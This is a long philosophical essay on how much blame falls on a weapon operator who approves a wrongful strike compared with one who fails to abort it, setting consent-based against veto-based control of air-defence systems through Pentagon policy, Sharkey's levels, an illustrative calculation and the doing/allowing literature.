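# Approving a strike and failing to stop one: operator blame under consent-based and veto-based weapon control

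## Two ways to put a person in charge of a weapon that can fire by itself

Many modern weapons can detect, identify and fire at a target on their own. Armed forces that field such weapons usually keep an operator in charge in one of two ways. In consent-based mode, the weapon fires only if the operator approves. In exception-based mode, it fires unless the operator aborts in time. Engineers call these management by consent and management by exception, while diplomats and campaigners more often speak of a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". Exception-based control has been common in air and missile defence for decades. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems of this sort, which protect ships, vehicles and bases against missiles, rockets or aircraft that may arrive too fast for a person to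 respond.

Weapons under either arrangement sometimes hit the wrong target. An operator who approved the strike did something that led to people's deaths, while one who failed to abort it may have done nothing during the whole episode. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that difference matters. Some think that failing to abort a wrongful strike is as bad as approving it. Others think that the operator who fails to abort only allows a harm, or that the answer depends on who activated the weapon. Another view is that veto-based control moves responsibility away from the operator and towards the commanders who chose it and the designers who built it.

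### One engagement in each mode

An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target, from selecting it to firing on it. For example, a battery of surface-to-air missiles might guard an airfield. Its radar detects an object, and its computer joins the radar returns into a track, a record of the object's position, height and speed. The computer then classifies the track by comparing it with stored profiles and with any identification signal from the object. If it classifies the track as hostile, an alert appears on the operator's screen. These steps are the same in both modes.

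In consent-based mode, the battery fires only if the operator approves. After an alert, he checks the track and any other information he has, such as flight plans, radio traffic, and the opinion of the person at the next console. If he has not pressed the approve button by the time an interceptor could no longer reach the object, the battery holds its fire. In exception-based mode, the alert starts a countdown, and the battery launches an interceptor unless the operator presses a button to stop it. He can consult the same information. The system's default is what it does if the operator does nothing, which is to hold fire in consent-based mode and to fire in exception-based mode. The veto window is the time between the system's announcement that it will fire and the last moment at which an abort still works.

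After launch, the operator can command some interceptors to break off or self-destruct. Others are "fire and forget" weapons, which nobody can recall.

In exception-based mode, a person still decides to use force, but does so early and for targets that nobody has yet seen. They make this decision by activating the weapon, which means switching it into a mode in which it can fire without further approval for each target. Horowitz and Scharre describe human control over supervised defensive systems as a combination of setting the rules of engagement, deciding to activate the system, and watching it in real time so as to switch it off if circumstances change.

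Suppose the battery's computer mistakes a returning friendly aircraft for a hostile missile, and the alert gives the operator 15 seconds. The interceptor cannot be recalled. In consent-based mode, the operator studies the track, judges it hostile and presses approve, and the pilot dies. In exception-based mode, the same operator studies the same track for the same 15 seconds, makes the same judgement and leaves the abort button alone, and the pilot dies. The operator, information and result are identical, but the cases differ in whether he pressed a button and in what the battery would have done without him. If he had fainted in the first second, the pilot would have lived under consent-based control but died under exception-based control.

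### Official categories and Sharkey's levels

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets the official American terms. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The computer may still find, track, identify and rank potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which of them to engage. The battery in consent-based mode fits this definition. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subclass designed so that operators can step in and terminate an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Exception-based mode falls into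 this subclass.

So the same battery counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its setting. The Department puts a weapon with both kinds of mode through the procedure for autonomous weapons, under which three senior officials must normally approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems are exempt from that review, including those that defend occupied bases and crewed platforms by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select materiel targets (equipment, not people). The example battery, which is built to shoot down missiles, would be exempt.

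American policy does not require consent-based control, according to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), though people often assume it does. The 2012 definition in the Pentagon's directive referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text dropped the word "human", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The wording may change again. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026).

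Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons, proposed a finer division in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which adapts research on how people supervise machinery into five levels of control. The table compares these levels with the two modes and the directive's categories. The match is approximate because Sharkey was ranking kinds of human thinking, while the Pentagon was sorting weapons for review.

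| Level | Who does what | Mode | Nearest category in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No computer proposal to approve or veto | Semi-autonomous at most |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Consent-based | Semi-autonomous |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Consent-based | Semi-autonomous |
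| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Exception-based | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no person involved | Neither | Autonomous |

Level 1 is Sharkey's ideal, and he could accept level 2 if the operator really does deliberate. He rejects the other levels, and therefore both versions of the battery. At level 3, he argues, operators come to trust the computer's answer and stop looking for information that contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. Level 4 has the same problem, and the short time to veto also leaves no room for doubt. On this view, moving from approval to veto makes an already unacceptable arrangement worse.

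Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, borrow the levels with small changes and reach a milder conclusion. They would require the two highest levels of human control for all weapons by default and let states agree on exceptions by treaty. One exception they would allow is level 4 for weapons that only defend against incoming materiel such as shells and missiles, as Phalanx and Iron Dome do, in settings structured enough to keep surprises rare. Their level 4 also omits the time limit in Sharkey's definition. The calculation further on suggests that a 15-second veto and a 15-minute veto do not belong in the same category.

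The label "on the loop" is less dependable than it looks. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) applies it to a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot but will not work until a person has selected the target. Under the Pentagon's definitions that rifle is semi-autonomous, and it holds fire by default. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For questions of blame, it is safer to ask what happens if the operator does nothing than to rely on the label.

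### Where the division blurs

Even that test gives a mixed answer for some weapons. Suppose instead that the interceptor flies for 20 seconds and obeys a self-destruct command until 5 seconds before impact. The operator, in consent-based mode, approves at second 15. From then until second 30 the missile will hit unless he stops it, so he has a 15-second veto window. If he sees his mistake at second 20 and does nothing, he has both approved the strike and failed to abort it. (In exception-based mode, the same interceptor would lengthen the veto window from 15 seconds to 30.) Sharkey wants every weapon to have some such way to call off an attack. Horowitz and Scharre had already objected to an earlier version of this demand from his committee. They said that nobody could stop a projectile in flight until recent, advanced weapons made it possible, and that the rule would arguably outlaw weapons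 as old as the sling.

An operator can also approve a strike on targets he hasn't assessed. The directive lets him select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class, such as every aircraft of a certain model. If he approves an attack on a flight of six and one is a friendly aircraft that has strayed into the formation, he has consented to a strike on an aircraft he never assessed.

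Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a harder case, the British Brimstone missile. In one of its modes, a person marks out a "kill box" and the missile searches it for targets. The person must believe that there are valid targets inside, since otherwise the missile would be wasted, but the missile picks which one to hit. They treat this as a borderline case and conclude that the weapon, not its user, makes the targeting decision. The Royal Air Force seems to have had a similar worry about an earlier Brimstone, which had only the autonomous mode. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the service had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

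A weapon can also switch modes during an engagement. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commanders and operators intended must either terminate it or obtain further input from an operator. An exception-based weapon designed to obtain that input becomes consent-based when it reaches those limits.

An operator's approval can mean little in practice. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. This is formally consent-based control, but the person knows nothing about any target. An American delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons similarly said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over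 autonomous systems*). A veto can mean just as little. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. A commander can switch it off, but the machine monitors and reacts so much better than a person can that the entry classes the gun as out of the loop. The entry treats the difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons as generally one of degree.

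Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, which includes whether an operator can override the machine's decision, from indirect control, which is how far people can trust the machine to perform as intended. Exception-based mode depends more on indirect control because, if nobody looks at an alert, only the earlier work of designers and testers can keep a wrong classification from leading to a launch.

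### A thousand alerts

A small calculation shows how much the choice of default changes. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the battery raises 1,000 alerts over some period, all of them hostile according to the computer, and let

- e = 0.02 be the share of alerts that are misidentified, so that 20 of the 1,000 are friendly aircraft and 980 are real missiles;
- r = 0.7 be the chance that the operator assesses an alert in time;
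- d = 0.5 be the chance that an operator who assesses a misidentified alert spots the error;
- f = 0.05 be the chance that an operator who assesses a real missile wrongly rejects it.

We also assume that the operator never approves or aborts an alert without assessing it, and that he is equally attentive and accurate in both modes. Each alert then falls into one of six groups.

| Alert | What the operator does | Number | Consent-based | Exception-based |
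|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | Assesses it, spots the error | 7 | Held | Aborted |
| Friendly aircraft | Assesses it, misses the error | 7 | **Fired on** | **Fired on** |
| Friendly aircraft | Does not assess it | 6 | Held | **Fired on** |
| Missile | Assesses it, accepts it | about 652 | Fired on | Fired on |
| Missile | Assesses it, wrongly rejects it | about 34 | Let through | Let through |
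| Missile | Does not assess it | 294 | Let through | Fired on |

The number of wrongful strikes is 1,000·e·r·(1−d) = 7 under consent-based control and 1,000·e·(1−r·d) = 13 under exception-based control. The six extra strikes come from alerts that nobody assessed. The other seven occur in both modes because an operator looked at the track in time but misjudged it, and so would approve the strike in one mode and not veto it in the other.

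Consent-based control saves the six friendly aircraft but lets through more missiles. About 328 get through, or 1,000·(1−e)·(1−r+r·f), compared with about 34, or 1,000·(1−e)·r·f, under exception-based control. The difference is 294, or 49 more missiles let through for every friendly aircraft saved. That ratio equals (1−e)/e, so it depends only on how often the computer is wrong, not on the operator. If the computer were wrong in 20 per cent of its alerts, the ratio would be 4 to 1. A commander's choice between the modes therefore rests largely on e, along with a judgement of how bad each kind of error is. The Department of Defense states its own view in the directive's glossary, where minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not "never engaging targets".

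The fewer alerts the operator has time to assess, the more the two modes differ. If he assessed every alert in time (r = 1), both modes would produce ten wrongful strikes, because the default would never apply. If a massed attack left him time for only one alert in five (r = 0.2), consent-based control would produce two wrongful strikes and exception-based control eighteen, but consent-based control would also let through about 794 of the 980 missiles. These batteries are meant for massed attacks, so the modes differ most in the situation that leads armed forces to choose exception-based control.

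These assumptions may be wrong. If the operator behaves like the person with the light bulb and approves half of the alerts he has not assessed, consent-based control leads to ten wrongful strikes. If he approves all of them, it leads to thirteen, the same as exception-based control. The figure for exception-based control may also be too low. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that people trust a machine's decisions too much, and that the problem gets worse when their only role is to override it. If that lowered the chance of spotting an error from 0.5 to 0.3 in exception-based mode alone, wrongful strikes there would rise from thirteen to about sixteen, and the extra three would come from alerts the operator had assessed.

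### Three kinds of failure to abort

The table also shows that "failing to abort" covers different conduct. The example has six unexamined failures to abort, in which the operator did not assess the alert within the window, and seven mistaken ones, in which he assessed it in time but wrongly judged the target valid. In a knowing failure to abort, he saw in time that the strike was wrong and could have stopped it, but did not. The example has none of these, because the calculation assumes that an operator who spots an error always acts on it. There would be one if he let one of the seven errors he spotted go uncorrected, perhaps out of malice or because he was afraid to overrule the system in front of his superiors.

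To judge whether failing to abort is as bad as approving, one has to separate these cases, because not all of them have a counterpart in consent-based mode. A mistaken failure to abort corresponds to a mistaken approval, as in the 15-second example. A knowing failure to abort corresponds to approving a strike that one knows to be wrong. An unexamined failure to abort has no close counterpart, because under consent-based control an alert that nobody examines normally leads to no strike. The nearest case is approval by reflex, but an operator who approves without looking has at least chosen to press something, whereas one who fails to abort may have been working through three other alerts in the same 15 seconds, or may have been asleep.

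Three judgements about the operator also need separating: whether his conduct helped cause the pilot's death, whether it was wrong, in the sense that there was decisive reason to act otherwise, and whether he is to blame for it. The answers can differ. Suppose the aircraft's identification equipment had failed and its height and speed matched a missile's. The operator who approves the strike then helps cause the death of a pilot whom there was decisive reason to spare, but it is hard to blame him, since a careful person in his seat would have done the same. If instead he recognises the friendly aircraft and decides to let the interceptor kill the pilot, but the interceptor misses, he is plainly at fault even though he has caused no death. A claim that approving and failing to abort are "the same" could be about any of these judgements, and someone can accept it for one and reject it for another.

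Much of the philosophical argument depends on a distinction between doing harm, which means bringing it about, and allowing harm, which means not preventing harm that is already on its way. Someone who pushes a stranger into a river does harm, while someone who walks past a drowning stranger without throwing a rope allows it. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. It might therefore be permissible to let one person drown in order to reach five others, but not to drown one person to save five. The doctrine seems to favour the battery operator in exception-based mode, who only let the interceptor go, over his counterpart, who launched it. But that depends on whether the launch was already on its way when the alert appeared, and the operator may have activated the battery himself an hour earlier.

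## The view that failing to abort is as bad as approving

Whether the launch was already under way matters only if doing harm differs morally from allowing it. Some philosophers deny that it does, and others accept the difference but think it has little to do with blame. Both groups would blame an operator who fails to abort a wrongful strike as much as one who approves it, provided that both operators knew the same things and had the same motive. The arguments for this view come mostly from medical ethics and political philosophy, so they apply to a missile battery by analogy.

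### The drowned cousins

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, attacked the American Medical Association's policy on dying patients, which condemned mercy killing but let doctors stop extraordinary treatment. He thought the policy rested on the assumption that killing is worse than letting die, and he tested that assumption with two cases meant to differ only in whether a man kills a child or lets him die. Smith will inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way and sneaks into the bathroom with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones does nothing but watch him drown, ready to push the child's head back under if necessary.

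Rachels saw no reason to think better of Jones, who had the same motive and aim as Smith. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could partly defend himself by saying that he only let the child die, but Rachels thought this was no defence. He concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He later named this claim the Equivalence Thesis in *Killing and Starving to Death* (Rachels, 1979).

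To match these cases, the battery operator needs a motive. Suppose the pilot is his rival for a promotion, and he recognises the friendly aircraft five seconds after the alert. In consent-based mode he presses approve, and in exception-based mode he watches the countdown, ready to launch by hand if it stalls. He could tell an inquiry that he only let the battery fire, but Jones makes the same plea.

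The argument also applies to honest mistakes. Rachels wrote that if a doctor lets a patient die out of kindness and the illness turns out to have been curable, the decision is as regrettable as if the doctor had given a lethal injection. Similarly, in the 15-second example, the same operator makes the same wrong judgement about the same track in both modes. "Regrettable" is weaker than "blameworthy", but if the operator was careless, it is hard to see why the carelessness would be worse in one mode than the other.

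However, all of these people made a decision. Rachels treats letting someone die as a kind of action that one performs by not doing something else, as a man can insult another by not shaking his hand. A man who never noticed the offered hand has not insulted anyone, though he may have been inattentive. Similarly, an operator who spends the 15 seconds on three other alerts has not decided to let the fourth launch go ahead. Rachels can also accept that most operators who fail to abort are less to blame than most who wrongly approve. He separates whether killing is worse in itself from whether most actual killings are worse than most actual cases of letting die. Operators who fail to abort may typically have had less time or information, which would explain the difference.

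### Objections to the pair

The philosopher Scott Hill denies that the bathtub cases match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he points out that Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let his cousin die. *Positing a difference between acts and omissions* similarly argues that this difference in their options matters morally even if both men chose equally heinous ones. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and insists on killing him. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

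The two operators are mismatched in the same way. In consent-based mode, the operator can launch or leave the pilot alone. In exception-based mode, he can abort, let the countdown run or, if the console allows it, launch by hand. Hill's third man corresponds to an operator who aborts the automatic launch and then fires an interceptor himself so that the kill is his own.

Some critics reply that a man who insists on killing rather than letting die has a worse character but has not done anything worse. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, answers that we would not think worse of a killer for insisting on wearing a green shirt rather than a red one, so if it is worse to insist on killing, that must be because killing is worse than letting die. But the wish to do the killing in person might also show a deeper hatred of the victim, which would explain our reaction without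 the doctrine of doing and allowing.

Zak Kopeikin tried to repair the pair of cases by giving both men the same options. Each finds his cousin drowning, does not care how the child dies, and flips a coin. One man's coin lands heads, so he holds the child under, while the other's lands tails, so he stands by. The two seem equally bad. Hill shares this intuition but distrusts it, because he thinks people see different acts as alike when the role of luck is obvious. His example is two drunk drivers who mount the same kerb, only one of whom kills a family. That driver seems to have done something worse until we notice that only luck separates them.

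If Hill is right, the 15-second example is a poor test too. A commander picks the mode, so for the operator it is as much a matter of luck as a coin toss, and the example makes this obvious. The two operators would then look equally bad whether or not they are, so the example would not show that they are equally bad or that they differ.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm distinguishes Smith from Jones by claiming that it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, to bring the child back. By the same test, if killing an operator would bring back the pilot, we could presumably kill the malicious operator who approved the strike but not the one who let the countdown run. But Kamm's test concerns the losses we may impose on a wrongdoer, and someone could agree with her about those and still blame both operators equally.

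Smith and Jones may also both be so wicked that we fail to notice a smaller difference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* attributes this criticism to Richard Trammell. It doesn't apply to the honest operators in the original 15-second example, since neither wishes the pilot any harm. But they deserve so little blame that we might again miss a difference between them.

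Shelly Kagan's objection is more general. Even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, he argues, it does not follow that killing and letting die are always equally bad when other things are equal. That inference depends on what he calls the Additive Assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of fixed amounts contributed by each of its features. If that were so, a feature that made no difference in one pair of cases could make none in any other. But features might combine in some other way, for example by multiplying. Someone could also produce an equally well-matched pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die, and the same inference would then prove that killing is worse.

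An invented formula shows how this could work. Suppose that the wrongness of a person's conduct is

h − g/w,

where h is the harm to the victim, g is the good that the conduct achieves, and w is 1 for allowing harm and 10 for doing it. If someone lets one person drown in order to reach five others, the result is 1 − 5 = −4, so he does no wrong. If he drowns one person to save five, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so he does. In the bathtub cases, g is zero, because an inheritance does not count in favour of a child's death, so the result is 1 for both Smith and Jones. Doing and allowing differ a great deal under this formula, but the bathtub pair cannot detect it.

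*Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996) defends Rachels, arguing that if the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in one properly matched pair of cases, it cannot matter in itself. Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, examined such pairs and found that what stood out most was how persistently people disagree about them. She concluded that they do not make a compelling case for either side. For the battery, the bathtub cases support the limited conclusion that "I only let it fire" is no excuse for an operator who wanted the pilot dead.

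### Justification and blame

One can reach that conclusion without rejecting the doctrine of doing and allowing. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the doctrine, arguing that people's rights make harmful action harder to justify than harmful inaction. But he thinks that arguments from cases like the bathtub misunderstand the doctrine, which is mainly about what can justify a harm and much less about how bad an unjustified harm is.

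Quinn's analogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, concerns break-ins. You have a right against the police entering your home without your permission, and a similar right against ordinary citizens. The right against the police is easier to override, since they sometimes have good reasons to enter that a neighbour would lack. But an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. Quinn's explanation is that blame for violating a right "depends very much more on motive and expected harm" than on how easily the right can be overridden.

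Likewise, the pilot has a right that the operator not shoot him down, and perhaps a weaker right that the operator stop an interceptor that is about to be launched. The operator needs less of a reason to override the weaker right, but the jealous operator has no justification for overriding either. His motive and the harm he expects are the same whether he approves the strike or lets it proceed. An honest operator who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the track is friendly also expects the same harm in both cases, a tenth of a pilot's death.

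The modes still differ in some cases, because under the doctrine the same evidence may justify letting a strike go ahead but not approving it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an operator may approve a strike only if the chance that the target is friendly is below 5 per cent, but may let a countdown run if it is below 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, he would be wrong to approve but not wrong to let the countdown run. At 50 per cent, he would be wrong to do either, and Quinn would judge him by his motive and the expected harm. So a mistaken failure to abort is as bad as a mistaken approval when the evidence was plainly too weak for a strike, but the failure to abort may be easier to defend in closer cases. Someone who rejects the doctrine would use a single threshold for both modes.

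By Quinn's standard, an operator who fails to abort a strike because he didn't examine the alert rarely deserves much blame. If 2 per cent of alerts are misidentified, as in the earlier calculation, an operator who skips one to deal with another has a good motive for running a 2 per cent risk of letting a friendly aircraft be hit. He would deserve more blame if he skipped the alert because he was playing cards.

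### The operator as lifeguard

A policeman who breaks in without justification also abuses his office, and the operator holds an office too. An army that uses exception-based control posts him at the console to stop wrongful strikes, much as a town employs a lifeguard to save swimmers. A lifeguard who leaves a swimmer to drown fails to help, as a passer-by would, and also fails to do the one job he was given.

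This duty to prevent harm helps explain why we blame the operator in particular. On many accounts of causation, failing to prevent something can be one of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of houseplants that die because somebody did not water them. In that sense, the operator's failure to abort helped cause the pilot's death. The same is true of a cook who happened to be standing behind him and could have reached the button, but it was the operator's job to stop wrongful strikes.

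The duty also begins before the alert. A lifeguard has to watch the water, so he is at fault if he misses a drowning swimmer because he was reading a magazine. By the same reasoning, an operator is at fault for failing to abort a strike he never examined if he negligently fell asleep or wandered off. Neither Rachels's argument nor the argument from consent covers such a case easily. But the duty does not require the impossible, so a lifeguard with four swimmers in trouble at once is not to blame if he cannot reach the fourth.

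The comparison is imperfect because a lifeguard who pulls out a swimmer who was only waving does little harm, whereas an operator who wrongly aborts may let a real missile reach the airfield. The operator's job is to stop wrongful strikes and let the others go ahead, so he cannot do his duty by aborting whenever he has any doubt.

It is also unclear how far a post creates moral duties. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, argues that the duties attached to a position carry no moral weight by themselves, since a Gestapo leader has such duties in the same sense as a baseball manager. People who take a post voluntarily are bound because they undertook to do the job. Simmons considers an army medic who leaves a tent full of wounded men and spends the afternoon in a Saigon bar. If he volunteered, he has broken an undertaking. If the army conscripted him, he has still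 done wrong, but only because everyone has a duty to help people in need, and he was there and had the skills to help.

If this is right, a volunteer at the console has a special duty to stop wrongful strikes, but a conscript has only the ordinary duty to rescue. That duty is still strong, since he can save the pilot by pressing a button. The case for the conscript's having a special duty may also be stronger than Simmons allows. The pilot flies home past the battery partly because he trusts that somebody is watching it, and the commander might not have activated it if nobody were. A conscript who takes his seat and lets them both depend on him has arguably taken on a special duty, even though he never chose to join the army.

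If killing is worse than failing to rescue, the operator's duty to keep the battery from firing at friendly aircraft does not make failing to abort as bad as approving, because he has that duty in both modes. An operator who knowingly approves a strike on a friendly aircraft violates the duty not to kill as well, while one who lets the countdown run violates the duty to rescue as well. Similarly, most people would probably think a lifeguard who holds a swimmer underwater does something worse than one who watches a swimmer drown, even though both violate the duties of their job.

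There are two ways around this. First, Kagan's warning about adding up moral features applies here too, so a duty to prevent harm might make an omission much worse while making little difference to an act that was already very bad. Second, a person's role might turn an omission into a case of doing harm. Philippa Foot's example is an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about such cases. So the duty narrows the gap, perhaps greatly, but someone who believes in the doctrine can still think a small difference remains.

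### Silence as consent

Another argument treats the operator's silence as approval. We often take people to have agreed to something because they did not object when they had the chance. Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will move from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and in Simmons's view the members have consented to the change as fully as if each had called out "aye".

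He sets five conditions for silence to count in this way. The table applies them to the 15-second veto window.

| Simmons's condition | The operator facing one alert | When the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consent is clearly appropriate, and the person is awake and aware of the situation | Satisfied if he sees the alert and knows that the battery will fire | He is asleep or busy with another alert |
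| There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and he knows how to object | The period is definite, but 15 seconds may be too short for the checks he needs to make | Four alerts arrive at once |
| He can tell when the period ends | The countdown shows him | The abort stops working before the countdown reaches zero |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | He presses one button | He must enter a long code or find a superior officer |
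| Objecting does not cost him dearly | An abort costs him nothing in itself | He faces prison if he aborts wrongly |

An operator who knows that the aircraft is friendly and has a working abort button can meet all five conditions. Fear of annoying his superiors would not change this, since Simmons says that the board members' silence is consent even if they are nervous about talking to the chairman. A threat of prison would change it, because Simmons thinks that consent must be freely given. But such a threat could equally push an operator into pressing approve, so it is not a difference between the two modes.

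An operator who fails to abort a strike because he mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile has agreed to a strike on what he took to be a missile. If consent must be knowing, he did not consent to a strike on a friendly aircraft, but neither did an operator who pressed approve because of the same mistake.

An operator who fails to abort a strike he never examined does not meet the conditions for tacit consent, since he must be aware of what he is silent about. Simmons criticises John Locke on similar grounds. Locke held that anyone who travels on a country's roads consents to its government, whatever he intends. A commander who claims that the operator approved every strike he did not stop makes the same error. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defines tacit consent more loosely, as the absence of active dissent. That may suit a theory of when governments are legitimate,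 but applied to the battery it would mean that a sleeping operator consents to every strike.

Even a knowing operator's silence differs from the board's. The members' silence gives the chairman the right to move the meeting, but the battery is ready to fire because somebody has already activated it. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* reproduces Raz's rival definition, on which an omission counts as consent only if the person believes that it will change another's normative situation, roughly their rights and duties. An operator might think that the commander gave all the permission there was to give by activating the battery. On Raz's definition, that operator has not consented, although he has let a man die whom he could have saved.

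Consenting to the strike also cannot make it permissible, because the pilot's life is not the operator's to give away. Simmons (1998) adds in *Forms and conditions* that consent binds only when its content is acceptable, so an agreement to commit a crime does not oblige anyone to commit it. The operator's silence can show at most that he accepted the strike. That counts against him when he knew what he was accepting, but it depends on his state of mind and so adds little to the other arguments.

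### Which failures to abort the arguments cover

| Argument | Knowing failure | Mistaken failure | Unexamined failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachels's matched cases | Covered, though Hill and Kamm dispute the match | Covered if the operator decided on the same evidence | Not covered, since he made no decision |
| Quinn on blame | Covered if nothing justified letting the strike go ahead | Covered if the evidence was too weak in either mode | Rarely covered |
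| The duty of the post | Covered, with perhaps a small gap left | Covered if he was careless | Covered only if he neglected his watch |
| Silence as consent | Covered if he could object freely | Covered as far as a mistaken approval counts as consent | Not covered |

The equivalence view is therefore most convincing when the operator knowingly fails to abort, which is probably rare, and least convincing when he never examined the strike. In the earlier calculation, the six strikes the operator did not examine accounted for all the extra wrongful strikes under exception-based control. If he was busy with other alerts when those six aircraft appeared, none of the four arguments gives much reason to blame him.

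## The view that failing to abort is only allowing harm

Someone can blame the jealous operator equally in both modes and still think that launching an interceptor differs morally from failing to stop one. In consent-based mode the operator starts the strike, but in exception-based mode the battery is already about to fire when the alert appears. The commander who activated it, the engineers who built it and the computer that misidentified his aircraft have already put the pilot in danger, and the operator is the one person who could still save him. If the operator does nothing, the pilot is no worse off than if no operator had been there. On this view, failing to abort is only failing to save the pilot, which takes less to justify than killing him by approving the strike.

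The difference between doing harm and allowing it matters most when the operator has a good reason for what he does. Suppose a battery in veto-based mode is about to fire at two friendly aircraft, a fighter with one person aboard and a transport with five, and the operator has time to abort only one launch. He may surely save the transport. Suppose instead that the battery is in consent-based mode, an enemy missile is closing on the transport, and the fighter is so near the missile that an interceptor would destroy it too. If the operator approves the launch, one person dies and five live, as before, but many people would hesitate to say that he may approve it.

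These cases are modelled on a pair in Foot's *Killing and Letting Die*. In the first, rescuers driving to save five people from the tide hear of one person in danger elsewhere. Foot thinks they may leave him to die. In the second, he is trapped on the narrow road to the beach and is in no danger unless they run him over. She thinks they may not drive over him to reach the five.

### Starting a sequence or letting it run

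Foot explains the difference by asking who started the sequence of events that led to a death, such as the poisoning or shooting that a coroner identifies as the cause. She calls whoever put the poison in the drink the agent of the death. Someone who fails to save a person from accident or disease is ordinarily not the agent. Foot's earlier essay, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), describes this kind of allowing as "forbearing to prevent". It requires a sequence already under way and someone who could step in but does not.

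The operator who lets the countdown run fits this description, because he could have interrupted a sequence that goes from the computer's mistake through the countdown and the launch to the pilot's death. The operator who approves is a little harder to classify, because in consent-based mode the computer makes the same mistake before he acts. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, discusses a similar problem. A rock is rolling towards a fork in a tunnel, and a man pushes it down the branch where someone is trapped. He did not set the rock moving, but he plainly kills the victim. Woollard therefore adopts a revision that Foot herself suggested, on which a person does harm if he either starts the fatal sequence or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped. On this view, the operator who approves does harm even if the computer began the sequence, because without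 his approval its mistake would have led to nothing. He also cannot excuse himself by saying that the battery did the killing, since Foot thinks that having someone killed, though not strictly killing him, seems just the same morally.

Foot's distinction does not depend on whether anyone pressed a button. She says a respirator that somebody had to turn on each morning would raise the same moral problems as the ones we have now. The two modes of weapon control also differ in what happens when nobody acts, but Foot can consistently treat them differently while treating the two respirators alike. The patient is ill whichever respirator the hospital buys, whereas the battery's default determines whether there is a fatal sequence when the operator does nothing.

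One might object that the pilot is in no danger until the interceptor leaves its launcher, so an operator who fails to abort during the countdown is not letting an existing threat continue. Quinn made a similar objection to Foot, using a man who usually fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day the man rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man has let his neighbour die, although it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before the man left. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* replies that what matters is whether the sequence is "appropriately independent" of the person's behaviour, not the order of events. The paper grants that this phrase needs explaining. It cannot mean causal independence, because a harm that someone allows usually depends on his behaviour too. The countdown is independent of the operator at least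 in the sense that it would run with nobody at the console, though its independence is less clear if he activated the battery himself.

### Counting the ways he could have moved

Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention*, distinguishes doing harm from allowing it without mentioning sequences. He describes a vehicle on ground that slopes down to a cliff. In Push, the vehicle stands unbraked and a man shoves it, so it rolls over the edge. In Stayback, it is already rolling, and a man could stop it by putting a rock in its path but does not.

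Bennett's test considers every way the man could have moved at that moment, including staying still, and compares how many would have led to the vehicle's destruction with how many would not. In Push, only a tiny share would have, so the man made it happen, whereas in Stayback nearly all would have, so he allowed it.

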